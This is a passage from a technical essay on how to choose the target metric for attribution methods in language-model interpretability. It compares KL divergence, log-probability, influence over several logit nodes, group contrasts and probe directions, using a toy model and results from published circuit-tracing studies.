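Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out this zero gradient and use other metrics because of it. Their method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection in a model, instead of running the model once per connection. KL divergence causes the same problem for any method that takes its only gradient on the unmodified run. A gradient taken on a disrupted run is generally not zero, because p′ and p differ there.

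A second-order estimate can also avoid the zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching in general. For a KL divergence in the toy model, the second-order term is half the probability-weighted variance of δ_v over tokens. The estimate is 0.451 for C, against a true value of 0.474, but only 0.024 for B, against 0.050. Like the log-probability score, it works for moderate changes and fails for class features.

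### KL divergence against the task's own metric

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm called ACDC. Starting from the output and working back towards the input, ACDC replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from an altered prompt. It removes the connection if this increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a fixed threshold. ACDC measures each change by running the model, so it works even when the gradient of the KL divergence is zero.

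Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with KL divergence and again with the metric earlier researchers had used for each task. They compared the connections ACDC kept with the circuits those researchers had worked out by hand. The figures below summarise how well they matched over a range of thresholds, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

| Task | The task's own metric | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric |
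|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | Logit difference | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Choosing a later year | Probability difference | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| John and Mary | Logit difference | 0.869 | 0.589 |

On the first task, KL divergence and the task's own metric perform similarly. According to the paper's text, the task's metric did better, but in its figures KL divergence is very slightly ahead. On the other two tasks, KL divergence performs much better.

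The likely reason is that a search for a high logit difference discards whatever lowers it, so the resulting circuit can overshoot the full model. Conmy and colleagues found circuits for the John-and-Mary task with logit differences above 15, although the full model's was 4.11 on their prompts. A search that minimized KL divergence would have rejected such circuits, because their output probabilities are very different from the model's. For the same reason, ACDC never recovered the two heads that lower the correct name's logit when it used the logit difference. With KL divergence it found them, but only at a threshold so low that it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported.

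Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed metric they tried, but add that the differences between tasks rule out a general conclusion. Their results with other methods support that caution. A method that learns which components to switch off did better with KL divergence than with the task's own metric on the John-and-Mary task (0.823 against 0.707), but on the other two tasks the results were within 0.01 of each other. A gradient-based method did slightly better with the tasks' own metrics on all three. Its results with KL divergence are hard to interpret, because the formula they give uses the gradient on the unmodified prompt, where the gradient of the KL divergence should be zero.

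Syed and colleagues computed gradient estimates using the tasks' own metrics. These estimates matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks, even when ACDC used KL divergence, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. So KL divergence helps a method that removes connections one by one and measures the result, but a method that needs less computation may still do better with a different metric.

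All these comparisons treat the hand-made circuits as correct. Conmy and colleagues report that the circuit for the John-and-Mary task has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model and a logit difference of 3.24, so it doesn't exactly match the full model on either measure. The comparisons could therefore penalize a metric for identifying something real that the earlier researchers missed.

### Integrated gradients

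Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients along a path. To estimate the effect of changing a feature's activation from a to a′, one takes m evenly spaced steps between the two values and computes

change in target ≈ (a′ − a) × (1/m) Σ_k [gradient at a + (k/m)(a′ − a)], for k = 1 to m

*SAGE* (2024), a paper on testing sparse autoencoders, uses a formula of this kind to get around zero gradients. The gradient of KL divergence is zero only at the start of the path, so the later steps supply the missing information. For deleting C in the toy model, the true value is 0.474. A single gradient gives 0, while the formula gives 0.56 with 5 steps and 0.48 with 50. The formula requires m gradient calculations instead of one.

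*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. *Beyond Patching* describes a version of that method with KL divergence as the target. It gives two reasons for the choice: the researcher doesn't need to pick a foil, and the method optimises the measure usually used to judge circuits, which is KL divergence from the full model. But using the same measure to find and test a circuit makes the test less independent, because a circuit found by minimising KL divergence ought to have a low KL divergence. A test on a different quantity would be better evidence of whether the circuit is right.

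Integrated gradients also improve attribution to the log-probability. In the toy model, we scale all four features together from zero to their actual values and average the gradients along the way. The scores are 0 for A, 0.17 for B, 1.07 for C and −0.27 for D. They sum to 0.97, which equals the rise in the log-probability of Paris from −1.39, when all four tokens are equally likely, to −0.42. C's score is now much closer to 1.16, the drop in log-probability when C is deleted.

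However, the scores sum to the output's rise from a baseline that the researcher has to choose. *Interpretability*, an online post that defends integrated gradients as an attribution method, calls the baseline a free parameter and notes that zero only looks like the natural choice. Using the features' activations on an altered prompt as the baseline would give different scores and a different total. A researcher who switches to integrated gradients to avoid choosing a foil may therefore end up choosing a baseline instead.

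Averaging along a path can also reduce errors that don't come from the softmax. Syed and colleagues compared their gradient estimates with exact patching in a small model, using the logit difference as the target. The estimates agreed only weakly with the true effects (an R² of 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. Since a logit difference involves no softmax at the output, the error must come from inside the network. In an attribution graph, freezing the attention patterns and normalization removes much of the nonlinearity inside the network, so the output softmax may be the largest nonlinearity left besides the feature thresholds.

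### When a softmax target is the right one

Log-probability suits questions about the model's loss, because it is the loss with its sign reversed. It also suits open-ended text, where no single token is an obvious foil. If the token's probability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, the factor 1 − p(w) varies less than tenfold, so averages over prompts are reasonably safe. Outside that range, log-odds are a better choice for averages.

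Probability is the right target when the probability itself matters. A developer who wants to know how often a model will sample a particular word cares more about the difference between 0.5 and 0.1 than the difference between 0.0005 and 0.0001, although the two differences are equal in log-probability. In such cases, it is better to delete the feature and record the new probability than to rely on a gradient. On a single prompt, attributing to the probability adds nothing, because it ranks features in the same order as attributing to the log-probability.

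KL divergence is the natural choice when a researcher wants a small part of the model to reproduce all of the full model's behavior on some prompts, including the effects of components that work against the right answer. It is less suitable for studying one answer, because it counts changes to every likely token. It also requires exact interventions or integrated gradients. Researchers need a second measure, such as the change in log-probability, to tell whether a feature helped or hurt.

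Whichever of these a researcher reports, it helps to also give the target token's probability, p(w). Readers can then recover the contrast with the competitors by dividing log-probability scores by 1 − p(w), or probability scores by p(w) × (1 − p(w)). Without p(w), they can't tell whether a score of 0.05 comes from a minor feature on a prompt where the prediction was uncertain or from the feature that made the prediction nearly certain.

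## Attributing to several likely tokens at once

A log-probability reduces the model's whole output to one number before attribution starts. An attribution graph can instead have a separate logit node for each likely token. After attribution, the researcher combines the attributions to those nodes into one score per feature, called influence. Pruning keeps the features with the most influence, so the way the score combines the tokens largely determines which features a published graph contains.

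### Which tokens get a node

Ameisen and colleagues add logit nodes for the most likely tokens, in order, until the nodes cover 95 per cent of the probability or there are ten of them. In the toy model, Paris and London have a combined probability of 0.899, so the rule adds Rome, which brings the total to 0.988, and leaves out "the".

They write that they chose the 95 per cent threshold arbitrarily and needed fewer than three tokens to reach it in the cases they studied. The graph for the made-up acronym needs only one logit node, because the model gave "DAG" a probability of 0.992. All 260 graphs in their quantitative evaluation needed at least two, because the evaluation excluded prompts on which the model was confident. The average scores from that evaluation therefore may not apply to graphs of confident answers.

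The exact threshold matters little when the model is nearly certain. If Paris had a probability of 0.94 and London 0.03, the rule would add a node for London, which it wouldn't do if Paris were at 0.96. But the influence calculation weights each node by its probability, so London's node would supply only about 3 per cent of the total.

The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues has the same defaults, all of which users can change. It uses at most ten logit nodes, aims to cover 95 per cent of the probability, and prunes the graph to keep 80 per cent of the influence among nodes and 98 per cent among edges. Each extra logit node takes one more backward pass, and the library handles up to 7,500 feature nodes by default, so compute is not a strong reason to stop at ten.

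### How influence combines the nodes

The calculation at the output end of the graph has three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge into a logit node.
2. Divide by the sum of those absolute values, so that the shares for each logit node add up to 1.
3. Multiply each share by the token's probability and add the results over all the logit nodes.

For a feature s that acts on the output directly, this gives

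influence(s) = Σ_w p(w) × |A(s→w)| / Σ_s′ |A(s′→w)|

where A(s→w) is the weight of the edge from s to the node for token w, and w runs over the logit nodes. The table works this out for the toy model with demeaned logits. Each cell has the signed edge weight, followed by its share of that node.

| Feature | Paris (0.657) | London (0.242) | Rome (0.089) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
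| B ("say a capital") | 0.5, 22% | 0.5, 29% | 0.5, 40% | 0.25 |
| C ("France") | 1.5, 67% | −0.5, 29% | −0.5, 40% | 0.54 |
| D ("Britain") | −0.25, 11% | 0.75, 43% | −0.25, 20% | 0.19 |

If Paris were the only logit node, each feature's influence would be its share in the Paris column. Adding the other two cities raises D's influence by about three quarters, and more than half of its new total comes from the London node. If the edges came from raw logits, A would rank first with 0.46, so demeaning is still needed when using several tokens.

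Features that act through other features get credit in the same way, because Ameisen and colleagues compute shares for every node, not just the logit nodes. If the matrix G holds all these shares, then

G + G² + G³ + … = (I − G)⁻¹ − I

gives the total over paths of every length. G covers single edges, G² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model. If the embedding of the word "France" supplied 80 per cent of the unsigned input to feature C, it would get 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43 through C, plus whatever its other paths contribute.

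Probability also affects which edges pruning removes. An edge's score is its share of the node it enters, multiplied by that node's influence, and a logit node's influence is its probability. The edges from B to Rome and from B to Paris have the same weight, but the first scores 0.40 × 0.089 = 0.036 and the second scores 0.146. Pruning therefore usually removes edges into unlikely tokens first.

### What influence leaves out

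Step 1 discards the signs. D has an influence of 0.19, but a reader can't tell from that number that D works against the predicted answer. A fifth of C's influence comes from its negative edges to the London and Rome nodes. The graph keeps the signs, and the interface by Ameisen and colleagues marks each edge with a plus or a minus, so a reader can recover them by looking at the edges one at a time.

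Dropping the signs prevents opposing effects from cancelling. Ameisen and colleagues note that features often affect one another through several paths, sometimes with opposite signs. If a feature raised Paris by 1 through one path and lowered it by 1 through another, its signed total would be zero, and pruning by that total would remove both mechanisms. Influence keeps both, but it can then rank a feature highly even though deleting it would change nothing.

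The normalization discards the size of each logit. D lowers the demeaned logits of Paris and Rome by the same 0.25, but this is 11 per cent of the total for Paris and 20 per cent for Rome, because Rome's total is smaller. Multiplying every edge into Rome by ten would leave the influences unchanged. The normalization helps when averaging over prompts, because the shares always sum to 1, so a prompt with a probability of 0.992 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.6. A log-probability score would shrink as the model becomes certain.

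Influence has no sign, so it is best read as an estimate of how much a feature matters to the output distribution as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues tested it against the effects of deleting features. In the toy model, including the rival tokens improves this estimate. Deleting D changes the output distribution more than deleting B does, but D has only half of B's influence when Paris is the only output node. With three output nodes, it has about three quarters. B still ranks above D, and C and B together hold just over 80 per cent of the influence, so default pruning would still remove D.

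#### Features that all the candidates share

The effect would be larger with a larger vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, B raised 200 capitals, and Paris, London and Rome kept their probabilities. With Paris as the only logit node, B and C would each have an influence of about 0.5. With all three cities as logit nodes, the influences would be 0.58 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.08 for D.

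B has the most influence because it raises the logit of every candidate. It supplies half the input to the Paris node, two thirds to the London node and nearly all of it to the Rome node. When the likely tokens all belong to one class, features that promote the whole class tend to have the most influence. Their influence explains why the model named a capital, but a researcher who wants to know why it named Paris should use a logit difference.

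### Why the scores can't simply keep their signs

It might seem better to skip the absolute values, attribute to each token's log-probability and average the signed scores, weighted by probability. This gives zero for every feature. The target vector for log p(w) is u_w − Σ_v p(v) u_v, and averaging it over the vocabulary gives

Σ_w p(w) u_w − Σ_v p(v) u_v = 0

For example, C's score is 0.69 for the log-probability of Paris and −1.31 for each of the other three tokens. Paris has 65.7 per cent of the probability and the others have 34.3 per cent, so the probability-weighted scores are 0.45 for Paris and −0.45 for the others combined. These cancel because any gain in one token's probability is a loss for the rest, which is also why the KL divergence has a gradient of zero on the unmodified run.

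Using only the top three tokens doesn't solve the problem. The scores are then tiny: 0.024 for B, 0.016 for C, 0.003 for D and 0 for A. B comes first because only the contrast between the three cities and "the" remains. This contrast is the gradient of the cities' total probability, which is a legitimate target, but for a different question from the one the researcher started with.

Signed averages of demeaned logits don't vanish, but the contributions of features that favour one candidate over another nearly cancel out. In the toy model, the averages over the three cities are 0.82 for C, 0.49 for B and −0.005 for D. D's positive effect on London almost exactly offsets its negative effects on Paris and Rome, so the explanation omits the "Britain" feature even though London was the main rival.

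### Where the top-token rule fails

#### Flat distributions

Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens. Ten logit nodes then cover only 20 per cent of it, and the choice of which ten tokens get nodes is arbitrary. The pruning code divides each feature's influence by the total before applying the 80 per cent threshold, so a finished graph that covers a fifth of the output looks as complete as one that covers 99 per cent.

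Researchers can deal with this by reporting the total probability of the logit nodes next to the graph. If it is well below 95 per cent, they can raise the limit on the number of nodes. When the tokens form a recognizable class, such as years or city names, attributing to the class directly is more informative than adding 40 nodes with nearly the same inputs.

#### Spelling variants

The lower-case "paris" was a serious problem as the foil in a logit difference, but it does much less harm here. With a logit of 6.8, it gets a node alongside Paris, London and Rome. C supplies most of the input to both spellings of Paris, so C still ranks first, with an influence of 0.60.

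However, variants use up nodes. If every answer comes in three forms that differ in capitalization or a leading space, ten nodes cover only three or four answers. A researcher can merge the variants into one node whose target is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated logits. For the two spellings of Paris, this weights their unembedding vectors by 0.55 and 0.45, and the node's probability is the sum of the two tokens' probabilities.

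#### Rival answers in one graph

A graph with logit nodes for both "Paris" and "London" contains the mechanisms behind both. The edges into the logit nodes show which answer a late feature supports, but earlier edges connect features to each other, and nothing marks an early feature as part of the route to "London". A reader who treats the whole graph as an explanation of "Paris" may wrongly conclude that the model used information about Britain to answer a question about France.

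Separating the answers takes little extra compute because the edge weights between features don't depend on the logit nodes' probabilities, which enter only when the code computes influence. A researcher can therefore build the graph once and prune it several times, each time giving one logit node a weight of 1 and the others 0. In the toy model, this turns the columns of the table into three rankings, with C first for Paris and D first for London. Long prompts require caution because Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save compute by tracing back only from the features with the most influence so far. A feature that matters for an unlikely answer might then never get its input edges.

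### Attributing to a chosen group of tokens

Sometimes the answer is a set of tokens. For example, the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" has 88 sensible continuations, from 12 to 99. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out how GPT-2 small handles this "greater than" task. Attributing to only the most likely year would partly explain why the model preferred that year to other valid ones, which has little to do with comparing numbers.

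The usual metric for the task is the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the others. To attribute to such a contrast, let S be the later years and T the years up to and including the start year. The log-odds between the groups are

log(P(S) / P(T)) = log Σ_{w∈S} exp(logit(w)) − log Σ_{w∈T} exp(logit(w))

and the target vector is

t = Σ_{w∈S} r_w u_w − Σ_{w∈T} r_w u_w

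where r_w is the token's share of its own group's probability. With one token in each group, this is the ordinary logit difference. Setting the weights to 1/|S| and 1/|T| instead gives the difference between the groups' average logits, which is linear, so the scores sum exactly to the target. With probability weights, the sum differs from the log-odds by the entropy of the shares within S minus the entropy of the shares within T.

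The table compares these targets in the toy model, where S is the three capitals and T is "the". It also includes the plain sum of the capitals' logits.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the capitals' logits | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Average capital minus "the" | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Log-odds of a capital against "the" | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.24 | 3.58 |

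The actual log-odds are 4.41, and the missing 0.83 is the entropy of the shares of Paris, London and Rome within their group. The plain sum counts the shared shift from A three times. Both contrasts remove A and rank B first, which is correct when the question is why the model named a capital.

The probability difference works well for measuring the effect of an intervention, but it saturates as a target for gradients. If nearly all the probability is on the hundred two-digit years, its gradient is 2 × P(S) × (1 − P(S)) times the vector for the log-odds, where P(S) is the probability of the later years. That factor falls from 0.42 when P(S) is 70 per cent to 0.095 when it is 95 per cent.

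#### Equal weights or probability weights

The choice of weights within a group can reverse a feature's sign. For example, on the prompt that starts in 1711, a feature might add h to the logits of the years 12 to 30 and subtract h from those of the years 31 to 99. It raises 19 of the later years and lowers 69, so with equal weights it scores −0.57h. If the model puts 90 per cent of the later years' probability on 12 to 30, the feature scores 0.8h with probability weights.

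Equal weights and probability weights are both valid, but they measure different things. Equal weights count 1799 as much as 1718, which tests whether a feature supports the rule "later than 1711". Probability weights show what pushed the model towards the later years it was likely to choose. Equal weights are also the same for every prompt with the same start year, which makes averages over prompts easier to interpret.

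#### The task with cross-layer transcoders

Features like this exist. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats the analysis of the task with a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers trained the transcoder, which has about 590,000 features, on GPT-2 small. They built one graph, for the 1711 prompt, and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely tokens, which gives 160 before removing duplicates. They then measured how much each feature raised or lowered the model's output for every possible end year, for every possible start year.

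One of the selected features was active only when the start year was between 6 and 14. It promoted end years from just above 10 to about 30 and suppressed larger ones. Another, the strongest input to the logit of "18", mainly promoted years above 60 regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. The neurons in the 2023 study fit the task better, suppressing years before the start year and promoting years after it.

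The difference may come partly from how the two teams selected their units. According to Goodfire, the earlier study combined statistics from many prompts, whereas the new one used a single prompt with an early start year. On that prompt, a feature that always favours large numbers is as useful as one that compares two years, because almost every large number is a valid answer. The researchers suggest the difference could also come from measuring each feature in isolation, when the model combines many.

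Replacing the ten tokens with a group contrast would still give credit to features that don't compare years. With equal weights, a feature that adds h to every year above 60 on all prompts scores 0.44h when the war starts in 1711 and 0.75h when it starts in 1780, because later years are always larger numbers than earlier ones. To find the features that compare years, a researcher also has to vary the prompt, for example by multiplying each feature's effect on the logits by the change in its activation between two start years. A feature with the same activation on both prompts then scores zero.

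A group contrast can also miss features that the top-token rule finds. Goodfire reports features that respond to whether a number is odd or even. A feature that added the same amount to every even year would raise 44 of the 88 years after 1711 and 6 of the 12 others, so with equal weights its score would be exactly zero. That score is correct for the "greater than" question, because the feature doesn't affect whether the model picks a later year. But the feature does affect which year the model picks, and the top-ten selection can find it.

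Selecting 16 features for each of ten tokens gives the tenth most likely year as many features as the first, whereas selecting by influence would weight each year by its probability. It also uses only direct edges, so it can miss features that act through other features.

### What recent papers use as their target

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the circuit-tracer library, describes attribution graphs as partly showing how a model came to "decide on a particular output". With the library's default settings, a graph explains a single output only if the model gives it a probability of at least 95 per cent. Otherwise it explains a weighted mixture of candidates, and papers that use the library don't always make this clear.

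Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used it to compare how small models complete equivalent sentences in several languages. They found that features in the middle layers were often shared between languages, while features in early and late layers were more language-specific. They describe pruning to the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on "the final logit", and the edges that account for 95 per cent. Under the library's defaults, that could mean from one to ten logit nodes.

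The number of target tokens can distort comparisons between languages. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one next word in English but spreads it over many in Arabic, the English graph could have one logit node and the Arabic graph ten. The Arabic graph would then contain features for several competing words, and it would look more diffuse even if the model used identical mechanisms for the right answer in both languages. Attributing only to the correct word in each language would rule this out. The problem affects the main finding about the middle layers less, because that finding also rests on a measure of how often each feature is active in each language, which involves no attribution target.

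Some graphs leave out the probabilities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, freezing the nonlinearities so that one backward pass gives the attribution scores. One of its two targets is the logit difference between the plural and singular verbs, used to test whether a circuit handles subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on that test in the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

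For questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, they use the sum of the five highest logits, citing Ameisen and colleagues for this choice. But a plain sum does not weight tokens by probability, so a token with probability 0.001 counts as much as one with 0.9, and scores for rival answers add together. In the toy model, the sum over the top three tokens ranks the features A, B, C, D, while influence ranks them C, B, D, A.

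The sum also affects which neurons are kept. Arora and colleagues keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.5 per cent of the summed logits. In the toy model, that threshold is 0.09. Adding a bias of 10 to every logit would raise the sum from 18 to 48 and the threshold to 0.24, which could exclude neurons even though the probabilities hadn't changed. If a model's top logits were negative, the threshold would be negative too, and neurons with no effect would pass. When the sum is positive, the rule also drops neurons that lower the likely tokens' logits, because it compares signed scores with the threshold.

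This doesn't undermine the main result of the case study, because the researchers tested it without relying on the target. From the 257 neurons they found for the Dallas question, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

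The target could still have affected which neurons they had to choose from. If the five most likely tokens after the Dallas question include several cities, summing the five gives extra credit to neurons that promote cities in general and relatively little to neurons that distinguish Austin from the others. Rerunning the trace with the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of another Texan city as the target would show whether the 257 neurons include the ones that raise Austin's logit relative to the other city's.

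## Attributing to internal concepts instead of tokens

Logit differences, log-probabilities and influence all start from the model's output. The general formula also works for any vector that reads the residual stream partway through the network, so a researcher can trace why the model represented something internally. The target can be an intermediate feature, such as "say DAG", or a probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a concept.

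### A feature as the target

When t is a feature's encoder vector, the frozen paths end at the layer where the feature reads the residual stream. The contributions, including the encoder's constant, sum to the feature's activation.

Suppose feature B ("say a capital") in the toy model has an activation of 2 because an earlier feature for the word "capital" contributes 3, a feature for country names contributes 1, and the constant is −2. Deleting the country feature lowers B's activation by 1, which equals the country feature's score. Deleting the "capital" feature leaves −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so B's activation falls by only 2 although the "capital" feature's score is 3. The scores match the effects of deletion only while B stays active. If B had been inactive, the sum would be negative, and its terms would show what kept B inactive.

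An attribution graph already contains these scores for every feature in it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which runs one backward pass from each node to compute the weights of all the edges into it. A researcher who wants to explain the feature "say DAG" can therefore take an existing unpruned graph and prune it with that feature as the only root. The result will differ from the graph for the token "DAG" because it leaves out whatever else raised that token's logit.

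For earlier positions in the prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues carry the target itself back through the attention heads. If a head gives position j a weight α, that position contributes

α × e′ · (OV x_j) = α × (OVᵀ e′) · x_j

to the feature. The vector OVᵀ e′ then serves as a new target at position j, where the researcher can split x_j into its own features, head outputs and embedding, and repeat the step.

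Feature targets also work when there is no next token to explain. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and builds each graph backwards from one chosen feature. The algorithm finds all the edges into that feature, keeps the sources above a threshold, and prioritizes which to trace next by how strongly each affects the target through the part of the graph built so far. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because a feature counts separately at every position. Merging the positions leaves about 1,000 nodes and preserves the total attribution, but it can hide positions whose effects cancel.

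Attributing to a feature's activation avoids several difficulties with logits, because the activation has a natural zero and needs no foil. However, a dictionary may spread one concept over many features, and a graph for one of them explains only that feature's part of the concept. The feature's label may also be wrong. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses feature-to-feature scores to improve automatic labels, which are usually based only on the texts where a feature is active.

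### Custom targets in circuit-tracer

Hanna and colleagues' code defines one type of target for tokens and another, CustomTarget, for directions. According to the library's release notes (decoderesearch, *Releases*), version 0.4.0 added attribution from chosen tokens or from any vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, such as the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors.

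To explain why the model preferred Paris to London, a researcher should therefore enter u_Paris − u_London as a single custom target. Entering the two tokens separately creates two logit nodes, and the influence calculation adds up their unsigned shares. In the toy model with demeaned logits, B would get about a quarter of the influence, even though its score for the difference is zero.

The influence calculation weights logit nodes by their probability, but other directions have no probability, so anyone who puts several of them in one graph has to decide how to weight each one. The backward pass from a probe also has to start at the layer the probe belongs to. A layer-14 probe, for example, gives a different value on the final residual stream, because later layers have added to the stream.

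### A probe as the target

A probe's score for a prompt is S = θ · x_ℓ, where θ is the probe's direction and x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. Using S as the target means setting t to θ at layer ℓ. Features in later layers get zero attribution because they can't affect S.

A token target can miss a feature that a probe detects. We can give the toy model's residual stream a fifth coordinate that no unembedding vector reads, and add a feature F ("insult") that writes 4 there. Every token target gives F a score of zero, and deleting F leaves the output unchanged. A probe that reads the fifth coordinate gives F the whole score of 4. In real models, few directions have no effect on the logits, but a feature's effect on the likely tokens can still be too small to survive pruning.

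*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) gives a more realistic example. A harassment report quotes an abusive message, and the model continues the report with a harmless word such as "removed". An attribution graph for "removed" explains why the model predicted that word, but it may not include the features that detected the abuse.

They tested this in two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with probes for four concepts:

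- **Toxicity:** abusive sentences against cleaned-up versions of the same sentences.
- **Sentiment:** positive against negative film reviews.
- **Reasoning:** questions that require combining several facts against questions that require recalling one.
- **Truthfulness:** true against false statements, including statements about cities and Spanish–English translations.

Each probe used 5,000 examples per class, a fifth of them for validation. The direction was the average activation at the last token of the positive examples minus the average for the negative ones, scaled to length 1. For each concept, Palit and colleagues traced the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, because a later layer may just carry forward what an earlier one computed. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, they traced layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for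 truthfulness.

For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph from the probe score and another from the next-token logit. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the logit graph, or in both. The table gives Gemma's average probe score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose top next token changed.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Logit-only features removed | Shared features removed |
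|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

The result is clearest for toxicity, where removing about 190 probe-only features lowered the score by 60 per cent without changing any predictions. Removing about 347 logit-only features changed every prediction but barely affected the score. A logit graph for these prompts would have left out features responsible for more than half of the toxicity score.

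For truthfulness, the probe-only features accounted for only 29 per cent of the score, and removing them changed a quarter of the predictions. Removing the shared features lowered the score by 93 per cent. The reasoning results are harder to interpret because the score was negative on every test prompt. Palit and colleagues take this to mean that the probe was detecting the absence of a reasoning signal at the last token.

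In Llama, removing logit-only features always changed the prediction, while removing probe-only features never did. The effects on the scores were less consistent. For example, removing the shared features raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67. The truthfulness probe was only 55 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing, and its graph had about 11 features of its own, so there is little to explain.

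### How separate the two sets of features are

Palit and colleagues found that, in Gemma, between 46 and 60 per cent of the features in each probe graph also appeared in the logit graph. For toxicity and truthfulness, removing these shared features lowered the score by more than removing the probe-only ones. These results don't support their conclusion that representing a concept and generating a token use "causally non-overlapping circuits".

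Some of the separation also follows from how Palit and colleagues chose the sets. Logit-only features are those that pruning left out of the probe graph, usually because they had little influence on the probe, so removing them should barely change its score. Any from layers after the probe can't change its score at all. The logit-only features aren't broken down by layer, so it is unclear how much of the near-zero effect was guaranteed.

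The reverse effect is more informative because pruning doesn't guarantee it. The many features pruned from the logit graph could still jointly change a prediction, and for truthfulness they sometimes did. They didn't for the other three concepts, which is good evidence that a token graph can omit much of what determines a probe's score.

#### Missing controls

The row labelled "Control" in the paper's full results is the run with nothing removed. A better control would remove the same number of randomly chosen active features, matched for layer, position and activation. Without it, the change in every prediction might only mean that small models break when they lose several hundred features. Two results make this less likely. Removing well over a hundred probe-only features left Gemma's predictions unchanged for three concepts. For toxicity in Llama, removing the logit-only set changed every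 prediction, even though that set was smaller than the probe-only set (about 203 features against 244).

A matched control matters more for the probe score because the score is linear in the features once the model is frozen. Removing the features with the largest positive contributions should therefore lower the score for any direction θ. Repeating the experiment with a random direction, or with a probe trained on shuffled labels, would show whether the toxicity direction differs from an arbitrary one. If a random direction also had about 190 features that barely affected the next token, the dissociation would be weak evidence of anything specific to toxicity.

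Counting changed predictions is also a coarse measure of the effect on the output. In the toy model, deleting B or D shifts the probability of Paris, but Paris remains the top prediction. The change rate can be 0 per cent even when probabilities shift like this or the continuation differs a few words later. Measuring the KL divergence from the unmodified output over several generated tokens would be a stricter test.

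### The zero point of a probe score

A probe's score S has the same weakness as a raw logit, because its zero point is arbitrary. To classify a prompt, Palit and colleagues compare its score with the midpoint between the two classes' average scores. A feature that adds the same amount to every prompt's score doesn't help separate the classes, but attribution to S still gives it credit.

One feature in the sentiment graphs may be of this kind. It appeared for 87 of 100 reviews and had nearly the same activation on positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues interpret it as marking the style of film reviews, but in their toxicity results they describe the same feature as responding to expletives and slurs, so at least one of these descriptions must be incomplete.

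The remedy is similar to choosing a foil. The toxicity data pairs each abusive sentence with a cleaned-up version, so a researcher can compute attributions for both and subtract them feature by feature. The result is an attribution of the difference in score between the two sentences.

The arbitrary zero also makes the effects of removing features harder to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. This reversed its sign and made its magnitude about five times as large, though Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude. They don't report how often a removal changed the probe's classification, which would be easier to interpret than the change in score.

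Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe was 90 per cent accurate in Gemma, but that figure is for a direction corrected for the spread within each class. They traced the uncorrected difference between the class averages, which could be less accurate.

### Predicting accuracy from the graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a probe graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They computed 35 statistics for each graph, including its density and how concentrated the influence was, averaged them over 100 prompts, and trained a regression model on the results for every concept and layer. In Gemma, the predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer.

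That correlation probably overstates how well the method would work on a new concept. Each pair of concept and layer was entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, but neighbouring layers could be split between the two. By the paper's own measure, graphs at neighbouring layers overlap by about 90 per cent from the middle of the network onwards, so a test layer often has a near-copy in the training data. In Llama, removing the differences in average accuracy between concepts lowered the correlation to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. Predictions in Llama for concepts left out of training were also poor.

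### Whether the model uses the direction

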